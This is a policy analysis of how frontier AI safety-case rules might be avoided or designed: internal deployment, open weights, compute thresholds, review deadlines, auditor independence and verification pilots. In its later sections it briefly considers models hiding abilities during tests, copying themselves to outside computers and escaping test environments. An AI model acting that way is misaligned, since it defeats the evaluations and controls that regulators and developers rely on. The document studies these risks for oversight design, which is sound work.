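In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* found that internal deployment appeared to be ungoverned. Lawmakers have since addressed part of the problem.

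California's law and New York's, which takes effect in January, define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a developer does not have to publish a report on a model it only uses itself. But Kwon and Casper explain that both laws require large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and to review those assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Developers must also send regulators a quarterly summary. Neither law defines "extensively", and regulators get no test data to check the summaries against. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill shows that legislators removed these assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential.

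EU law is less clear. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and Kwon and Casper argue that building a model into such a system usually brings the model under the act. But they also say that developers must submit the detailed Model Report only when they place a model on the market, so for internal models officials mainly see a general description of the company's procedures. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the act treats a model built into such a system as if it were on the market. A developer that used the model only in its American offices could also argue that the act doesn't apply.

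The US executive order of June 2026 ties voluntary government testing to a planned release. The America First Policy Institute calls this a loophole, though it notes that the order also mentions models under development.

Companies differ in whether they finish outside safety tests before broad internal deployment. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), one answer was that the tests had finished before, another that they had finished afterwards, and a third that only certain tests had come first. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after.

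Public disclosure is also uneven. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* recommends that companies report on internal models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. Anthropic's August report gives scores and uses for Model 2, but covers only the period up to mid-July, a month before publication.

### Release to selected partners

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. According to the system card, Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went only to a small number of trusted partners. OpenAI has similarly restricted access to some of its models for cybersecurity.

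A developer that releases a model only to partners gives up most of its customers but gets some revenue and learns how the model performs in real work. It also has less to prove, because it can check who its partners are and cut off anyone who misuses the model. In this respect, partner release resembles the FDA's TEMPO pilot, in which selected companies can offer devices under supervision before the devices are authorized.

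Releasing a model only to partners is a poor way to avoid current laws. In California and New York, giving a model to one outside company for its own work counts as deployment. The federal order's voluntary testing comes before release to trusted partners, so it covers this stage too. Developers could still use partner release to avoid a future law if that law applied only to models sold to the general public.

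The evidence suggests that developers made these releases for security reasons. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software does more good if the hospital gets it before criminals do, so the developer would want to control access even if assurance were free. Anthropic also sold Fable 5 to the public, which it would hardly have done if it had been trying to avoid the requirements for public release.

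Limiting access to selected partners has drawbacks too. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access to Mythos 5 three months after the first partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Under the federal order, government agencies use internal processes to decide which partners qualify, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), so companies that aren't chosen may not know why.

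### Open weights

A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone download and run the model. The developer gains users, goodwill and free improvements from outsiders, and doesn't pay for the computers that run the model. But it loses most of the revenue from selling access, and it can't withdraw the model, monitor its use or make people install a safer version.

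Publishing a model's weights doesn't avoid the state laws if the model is above their thresholds, because it makes the model available to third parties. The EU exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not those with systemic risk. A safety case is also harder to write for an open model, because users can remove its filters and don't need accounts that the developer could ban.

Open weights become an uncertified channel mainly after release. Someone can remove a model's safeguards and offer the modified model from a country with weaker rules, or run it at home. The original developer may have complied with every law, and whoever changed the model may be impossible to find.

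A wish to avoid these laws can't explain the best-known releases of model weights. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models or California's law applied. Regulation can prompt a company to release its technology, as when comma.ai released its driving software after a letter from NHTSA. But comma.ai was a small company that had not started selling its kit, whereas a frontier developer would be giving away the product that funds its next model.

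### Staying below a threshold

Laws that apply above a certain amount of training computation give developers a reason to stay just below it. Distillation makes this easier. A large "teacher" model produces answers, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on them. This can give the student abilities that would have been hard for it to learn from ordinary text.

How much computation the student model took depends on what the law counts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes two. Suppose a teacher model with 1 trillion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, generates 5 trillion tokens to train a student with 100 billion parameters.

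| What counts | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above the states' 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Also generating the student's training text | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| Also training the teacher | 1.33 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

The EU's act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which rules out the first row. California's law counts the compute used for the original training run and later modifications, which doesn't clearly include a separate teacher model. A company that trained the teacher itself would already be a frontier developer under that law, but it might not have to publish a report on the student model.

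*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) shows how much narrow accounting can leave out. DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3, but that total excluded the training of R1, a more powerful model that V3 had learned from. The case shows how a developer could understate a model's computation, but it doesn't show that DeepSeek was avoiding a law, because the $6 million was a published cost figure.

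Casper and colleagues would count everything the developer spent on the project, including the teacher model. They would leave out free models from other developers, since their costs are often unknown and everyone can use them anyway. To stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then treating it as free, they suggest counting anything it released openly in the previous six months or so. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks, so that a developer near the threshold isn't penalized for safety testing.

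Regulators would still have to check the figures that developers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November that asks the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computation and test results, because the heaviest duties it imposes depend on what developers declare. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, so staying under the threshold is a less reliable way to avoid those duties.

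Small models are cheaper to run and answer faster, so developers would distill them even without a legal threshold. Better evidence of avoidance would be an unusual number of models trained with just under 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations after the laws took effect. But outsiders usually have to estimate training computation, and an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is too imprecise to show whether a model is just above or just below a threshold.

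### Withheld regional releases

The best measurements concern models that developers released in some places but delayed or withheld in others. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for Britain was 7%. Meta's rates were the highest, at about 26% for the EU and 15% for Britain.

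Of the 68 delays and non-releases, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law and its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more barriers than text models. Nine cases had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or weak support for local languages. The attributions rely on public sources, including companies' own explanations, so they may overstate the role of regulation.

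Britain and the EU have similar data protection laws, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Delays have also become rarer over time. Both findings fit Stern's evidence that clear guidelines speed up the approval of medical devices.

The reasons people most often give for late European launches are data protection, competition law and the AI Act (Euronews, 2026). GovAI found no strong evidence that competition law or the AI Act delayed the models it studied. This is limited reassurance about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the data, and the Commission couldn't yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

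Developers didn't withhold or delay any publicly released model in the EU or Britain in the first five months of 2026. The biggest interruption came from the US government. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to foreigners, after reports that users could get around the safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30.

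A developer that stops selling in a region loses customers and escapes only some of the region's rules. New York's law, for example, covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so it would still apply to a developer with a research office in Manhattan that blocked New York customers.

### Do users move to other developers?

If a law slows some developers, their customers may switch to models that have had less testing. The closest substitutes come from other leading American developers, which mostly face the same laws. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. A 30-day review would leave American models ahead, but a year-long review could give users a reason to switch to the Chinese ones.

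Many users don't need the best model. A company that summarizes invoices can already use an open model and probably chooses by price, which assurance would barely change. Users who do need the best model, such as security researchers, are the most likely to notice a delay, and weaker models would serve them poorly.

Two gaps in access could help measure how readily users switch to rival products. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus in 2024, while it was the highest-ranked model, though developers could build on it from the start. In June 2026, Fable 5 users lost access for more than two weeks while rival products remained on sale. Figures on where those users went and how many came back would be better evidence than forecasts, but none seem to be public.

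Counting the products missing from a market may exaggerate the effect on users. European doctors, for example, made relatively little use of the stents that never reached the United States. But there are so few frontier developers that the absence of one leading model could matter much more than the absence of one stent.

### Reasons to expect little avoidance

Frontier developers have less to gain from avoidance than the companies in many of the earlier examples. Audit fees are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue. In Rogers's data, experienced device makers responded far less to cheaper approval than inexperienced ones did, which suggests that assurance cost matters least to companies like frontier developers. There are also so few frontier developers that regulators and journalists can watch each one.

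Business customers also give developers a reason to comply. Large companies commonly ask software suppliers for independent security audits, and a bank that lets a model answer its customers has good reason to ask for evidence of safety too. If approval raised demand for models, as American trials raised demand for stents, developers might seek it voluntarily. Developers also have reputations to protect. thezvi, who often criticizes Anthropic, credits the company with disclosing alarming information in its August report when it didn't have to.

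The carmakers show that size and reputation aren't enough to make a company choose a system that needs costly safety assurance. Mercedes and BMW could afford to certify Level 3 systems but had a good alternative in Level 2, whereas Waymo had no profitable business without driverless cars. Frontier developers that depend on selling access to their models are closer to Waymo's position, as long as the law covers every way of selling that access.

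These arguments are much weaker for internal deployment. Customers don't ask for evidence about a model they can't buy, and a developer's reputation suffers only if outsiders find out what the model did. The developer also benefits from the model's work every day without releasing it, whereas Waymo could not benefit this way from a car it kept off the road.

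## Design of safety-case rules for frontier models

A government that wants developers to seek approval can make approval cheaper or faster, make it more rewarding, or make the alternatives less attractive. The developer in the earlier delay example has $5 billion in revenue and a new model that would add $500 million a year in profit. If a law made it spend $10 million on a safety case and wait three months for a decision, the wait would cost it $125 million. Halving the cost of the safety case would save it $5 million, while cutting the wait to 30 days would save $84 million. For a start-up spending $20 million on a model, the $10 million safety case would be a bigger problem than the wait.

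### Tiers based on hazard

Regulators can lower the cost of assurance by asking for less evidence about less dangerous models. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would have six months to publish the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal is partly modeled on the biosafety system for laboratories, which requires far stronger protection for scientists working with Ebola than for those working with harmless bacteria.

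Tiered rules let scarce reviewers concentrate on the few models that could do great harm. They also protect smaller companies, one of the aims of OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar tiers for audits, with the cheapest as the baseline for frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Tiers are harder to assign to AI models than to pathogens, because a microbiologist knows what Ebola does before choosing a laboratory, but nobody knows how dangerous a new model is until someone tests it. If the next tier adds a $10 million safety case and a three-month wait, a test result just below the boundary is worth $135 million to the developer, so the developer has little reason to test thoroughly. Someone other than the developer should therefore check the result that decides the tier.

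The tests may not be ready. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint for relying on things that don't exist yet, including measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. A hazard scale due in six months would have the same problem.

Experience in other industries provides limited support for tiered rules. Rogers found that lighter rules brought more medical devices to market, but the FDA had been familiar with those devices for years. The FAA's NORSEE policy made approval easier for low-risk equipment, but there is little sign of wide adoption.

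### Reused evidence and shared test facilities

A developer often sells a large model along with smaller, cheaper versions. If thorough tests show that the large model can't help someone build a weapon, and a smaller version is weaker at every relevant task, the developer has a good argument that the smaller version can't either. It could then skip most of the capability tests on that version.

Evidence about safeguards is harder to reuse, because users may find it easier to get past a smaller model's refusals. Small losses can also add up over several updates. If each version is allowed to be 2% less reliable than the one before, the tenth update could be 18% less reliable than the version the reviewers examined. Regulators can prevent this by requiring developers to compare each update with the last fully assessed model, as the FDA does for devices with change plans.

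Public test facilities would spread the fixed cost of testing across developers. A government laboratory could build a simulated hospital computer network once and use it to test every developer's model for hacking ability. The results would be comparable across models, and developers couldn't train their models on tests they had never seen.

*The Frontier Scenario*, by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, illustrates government testing with a fictional company, Unicorn AI. Specialists from a national laboratory test Unicorn's model without its safeguards, using their own tools in an isolated environment. They get further on hacking tasks than Unicorn's staff did, and find that the model is above a danger threshold, where Unicorn had rated it just below. The story shows how such testing is meant to work, but it isn't evidence that real government testers would do this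 well.

A public laboratory also needs political independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI testing center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If politicians could influence the results, passing the test would be worth less to buyers, and a developer out of favor with them might expect to fail however safe its model was.

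### Fixed review times

In the Unicorn story, the company gives 45 days' notice before using a model internally. The testers have 30 days and can get more time only for a stated cause. If they find nothing, the company may proceed.

A review deadline reduces T in the choice model and makes it predictable, so the developer can plan its launch. It also stops a regulator from blocking a product by never deciding. But when silence counts as approval, an understaffed agency approves whatever it doesn't have time to examine. A developer could also submit a confusing safety case late and hope the reviewers run out of time.

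The review clock should therefore start only when the application is complete, and the regulator should be able to stop it if the developer withholds information. If the regulator misses a deadline for a system in the most dangerous tier, the developer could receive a refund of fees or an automatic appeal instead of approval. Developers would then bear more of the burden of slow government, which is a reason to keep that tier small.

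### Government purchasing and insurance

Governments can also reward approval by buying only from verified developers. One of RAND's models for improving AI security is a program that authorizes developers for federal use. Brundage and colleagues want audit requirements in public purchasing, with the strongest in areas such as health and defense.

A government can set rules for the AI it buys without new power over private sales, and other buyers may copy those rules. But the direct profit from government sales may be too small to persuade the largest developers to comply. The November proposal puts the Pentagon's spending on bringing in commercial AI at nearly $200 million in 2025. Even if one developer had received all of it and kept half as profit, that profit of nearly $100 million would not have covered the $125 million cost of a three-month wait. Federal spending has probably grown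 since then, but a government that badly needs the best model may waive its own rule.

The same proposal would require risk assessments and independent tests before the military or intelligence agencies use AI in high-risk missions. That would make military sales less useful as a way to sell uncertified systems, since a company like Daedalean could no longer avoid safety testing altogether by switching to military customers.

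Insurers could reward approval with lower premiums. Suppose a developer buys $200 million of cover for 3% a year, and an insurer offers 2% to developers that pass an audit. The developer saves $2 million a year, enough to pay for a $1 million audit. The insurer also has a reason to check that the audit is a reliable test of safety, because the insurer pays claims when the model causes harm.

Insurers have few past losses on which to base such a discount, and some may prefer to exclude AI altogether. Brundage and colleagues therefore want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests for exclusions, and to require developers that sell to governments to carry explicit AI cover. Insurance also works poorly for the worst harms, because an insurer that owes at most $200 million has no more financial reason to prevent a $20 billion accident than a $200 million one.

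Approval may also bring in private customers who can't judge safety for themselves. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) applies Akerlof's argument about used cars to AI: if buyers can't distinguish a safe system from an imitation, they won't pay extra for safety. It cites a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. The survey suggests investors would use a reliable certificate, but it doesn't measure how much more anyone would pay for a certified model.

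### Connecticut's verification pilot

In 2026 Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot that offers legal help as a reward. Private groups called independent verification organizations will assess AI models, and a company can volunteer to have its model verified. Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets these terms:

- The pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031, with at most five verifiers.
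- A company can use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage caused by the model. The harm must be of a kind the state approved that verifier to assess.
- The company can't use it in a case brought by the attorney general or a state agency.
- The protection is meant to exclude companies that acted recklessly, materially misled the verifier or failed to make a correction it required.
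- The verifier must have a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change, for example to its training data or intended use.
- The state can remove a verifier if a verified model causes the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent and the cause was a serious weakness in the verifier's methods.

Jurors may hear that a model passed, but the act doesn't require them to find for the company, so passing gives less protection than immunity would. The amendment that first added the pilot to an earlier bill also removed a safe harbor program (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, 2026). A second act then replaced that version of the pilot with a similar one that had new dates (Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, 2026).

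Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this approach, says the state sets safety goals and leaves the technical criteria to experts, who can keep up with AI better than legislators can. The act gives verifiers a larger role, because each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk, measurements and targets, and the state decides whether to approve the applicant. With up to five verifiers to choose from, a developer could pick the one whose definition is easiest to meet.

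The state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. Injury lawsuits often take years, so evaluators can count the companies that joined but probably can't tell whether verification changed a verdict or prevented an injury. They also won't learn much about catastrophic risk if most of those companies make ordinary consumer products.

### How legal protection could reduce safety

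In the choice model, legal protection raises Rc because the developer expects to pay less for harm, but this can also weaken its reason to prevent the harm. Suppose a $3 million safety filter would reduce a developer's expected damages by $5 million, so the developer installs it. If verification makes juries half as likely to find against the developer, the filter saves only $2.5 million, and the developer leaves it out unless the verifier requires it.

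Legal protection works well only if verifiers require most of the precautions that developers would have taken under the threat of lawsuits. Developers usually know their models better than verifiers do, so verifiers will miss some useful precautions. Rogers found that reported injuries fell when device makers lost a legal defense, which suggests the same danger, though that evidence is uncertain.

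Connecticut limits this damage by keeping state enforcement separate and trying to exclude reckless companies. A further safeguard would be to protect a company from liability only for harms that the verifier tested for, and only if the company had disclosed everything it knew about them. No developer could pay the full damages from a catastrophe, so protection from liability for catastrophes gives up less but is also a weaker reward.

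### Covering the developer instead of the release

If a rule requires a safety case only for public release, a developer releases a model if S − F > L, where, as in the previous section, S is the profit from sale, F is the assurance cost and L is the internal value lost. If the law requires the safety case before internal use, the developer pays F whether or not it releases the model, so F doesn't affect the decision and the developer releases the model if S > L.

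Suppose a developer could earn $500 million by selling a model or $400 million by using it only internally, and assurance costs $135 million. If the rule requires assurance only before release, the developer keeps the model internal, because selling it would bring in $365 million after assurance. If the rule also covers internal use, the developer sells, because internal use would then bring in only $265 million. Requiring a second review before release would restore part of the incentive to keep the model internal.

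The more important reason to cover internal use is that unreleased models have already caused serious incidents. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and groups including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute called for more examination of models before internal and external deployment, and for mandatory independent audits.

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would place duties on the developer. A company would become a frontier developer when it starts training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it plans to sell the model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use, and the very largest would have to hire a federally licensed verifier for continuing assessment (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).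 Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. At that rate, five days of penalties would equal the cost of a verifier that charges $5 million a year, so the deterrent is much stronger than in Illinois.

Some proposals apply earlier, during training. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal it is still working toward. In the Unicorn story, the first check comes after training, before internal deployment.

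A required check before internal deployment is hard to define because internal deployment rarely happens on one day. A few researchers try an unfinished model, then a team uses it for coding, then hundreds of copies run overnight on the company's own systems. If the law covers the first test, it delays the experiments that would reveal a danger. If it applies only after the company calls the model finished, the company may never do so. A workable rule might apply once a model can act on the company's real systems without a person approving each step.

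A law could use training computation to decide which companies to cover, which is convenient because companies know the figure in advance. Computation is less useful for deciding how much evidence to demand, since a distilled model can be dangerous with far less of it, so the law could base that decision on tested abilities.

### Resident examiners

The November proposal would also station federal examiners inside the leading AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities and would review safeguards while models are still in development. Their work would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

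Examiners who already know a model can review it faster, which lowers T. They also see models that the company never announces, so companies are less able to avoid review by deploying models internally. In the Unicorn story, examiners can ask why an internal test that used to take six weeks now takes two.

Twelve companies would need 120 to 144 examiners if each had a team of 10 to 12, the size of Unicorn's. AI companies pay far more than governments do for people with the necessary skills. Examiners may also come to share the views of the people they work beside, or hope to be hired by the company. Resident examiners are no guarantee against failure, since large American banks had them before the financial crisis of 2008. It would help to rotate examiners regularly and to have a separate team test the models, as in the Unicorn story.

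### Approval before release or provisional release

Under provisional release, a regulator lets a developer offer a model to a limited number of users while both watch for problems. The developer earns money sooner, and the regulator gets evidence that no laboratory test can provide. The FDA's TEMPO pilot takes this approach.

Suppose a tax assistant has a fault that costs users $1 million a week, and the developer needs three weeks to notice and fix it. Under provisional release, users lose $3 million, which the developer can repay. A 30-day review would cost the $5 billion developer $41 million and might miss the fault.

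Releasing a model to a limited number of users first works if someone notices the harm quickly, the harm stops when the developer withdraws the model, and having fewer users limits the damage. Having fewer users limits the damage from tax errors, but not from a model that could help one user start an epidemic, because the first thousand users might include someone who wants to start one.

| Harm | Would monitoring reveal it in time? | Would withdrawal stop it? | Suitable approach |
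|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tax advice | Usually | Yes, and the developer can repay losses | Provisional release |
| Harmful advice to people in a mental health crisis | Only if someone follows up with users | For other users, but a death is permanent | Small supervised trial first |
| Discovery of flaws in hospital software | Perhaps not, because attackers hide | No, attackers still know the flaws | Trusted partners first, so they can repair the software |
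| Working instructions for a dangerous pathogen | Perhaps only after an outbreak | No, the user keeps the instructions | Approval before release |
| Misuse of a model with published weights | Often not | No, the copies remain | Approval before publication |
| A model copying itself to outside computers | Perhaps | No, the copy keeps running | Approval before internal use |

Approval before release isn't reliable for the last three harms either, because a model may hide its abilities during tests. But these harms may be impossible to correct after release, so the developer should have to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable. A model that passes this check could still enter provisional release for its less dangerous uses.

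Provisional release also needs a believable threat of withdrawal. Once millions of people depend on a model, a regulator will hesitate to remove it. A permit that expires after six months unless the developer submits the promised data would put the burden of acting on the developer.

### Who pays the auditor

Cheap assurance can produce paperwork without making a model acceptably safe. The evaluation group METR (2025) publishes a sample safety framework, based mainly on the EU code, that any company may copy. METR doesn't believe the sample reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could still adopt such a framework, follow it and have an auditor confirm that it did.

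An auditor may have little reason to object if the developer chooses and pays it. A strict auditor loses customers to a lenient one, and with only a few frontier developers, losing one could ruin an auditor's business. Connecticut's verifiers must have policies against conflicts of interest, but the act doesn't specify who pays the verifiers.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment on making audits more truthful in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. The auditors reported more truthfully,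 and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show whether central payment alone would have worked, and AI safety cases are harder to check than factory emissions.

Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, and the regulator could assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want limits on moving between audit and industry jobs, and a body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) would begin with government examiners and add accredited private verifiers only when that market can resist capture. Using government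 examiners avoids the payment problem but depends on the government being able to hire enough experts.

### Finding a weak safety case

A regulator can repeat a random sample of the developer's tests. If a safety case relies on 100 tests and the developer has faked 20, a random sample of 10 has a 90% chance of including at least one fake. If the developer has faked only five, the chance is 42%. The regulator should therefore also choose some tests deliberately, starting with those the argument depends on most.

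Repeating tests won't reveal a danger that the safety case never considered. The regulator could check whether reviewers notice such gaps by occasionally giving them a safety case with a deliberate flaw. If they miss four out of ten planted flaws, their approval of a real safety case deserves less confidence. These checks cost little compared with a frontier audit and measure the reviewers' skill directly.

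Near misses can also expose errors in a safety case. If the case claims that a model can't escape its test environment and the model does, the argument was wrong even if nobody was hurt. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that three of the FRONTIER Act's four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm, and that developers would have 72 hours to report one. A regulator could compare each report with the safety case it had accepted, publish how often each auditor's conclusions proved wrong, and reexamine other models whose safety cases rely on the same argument.
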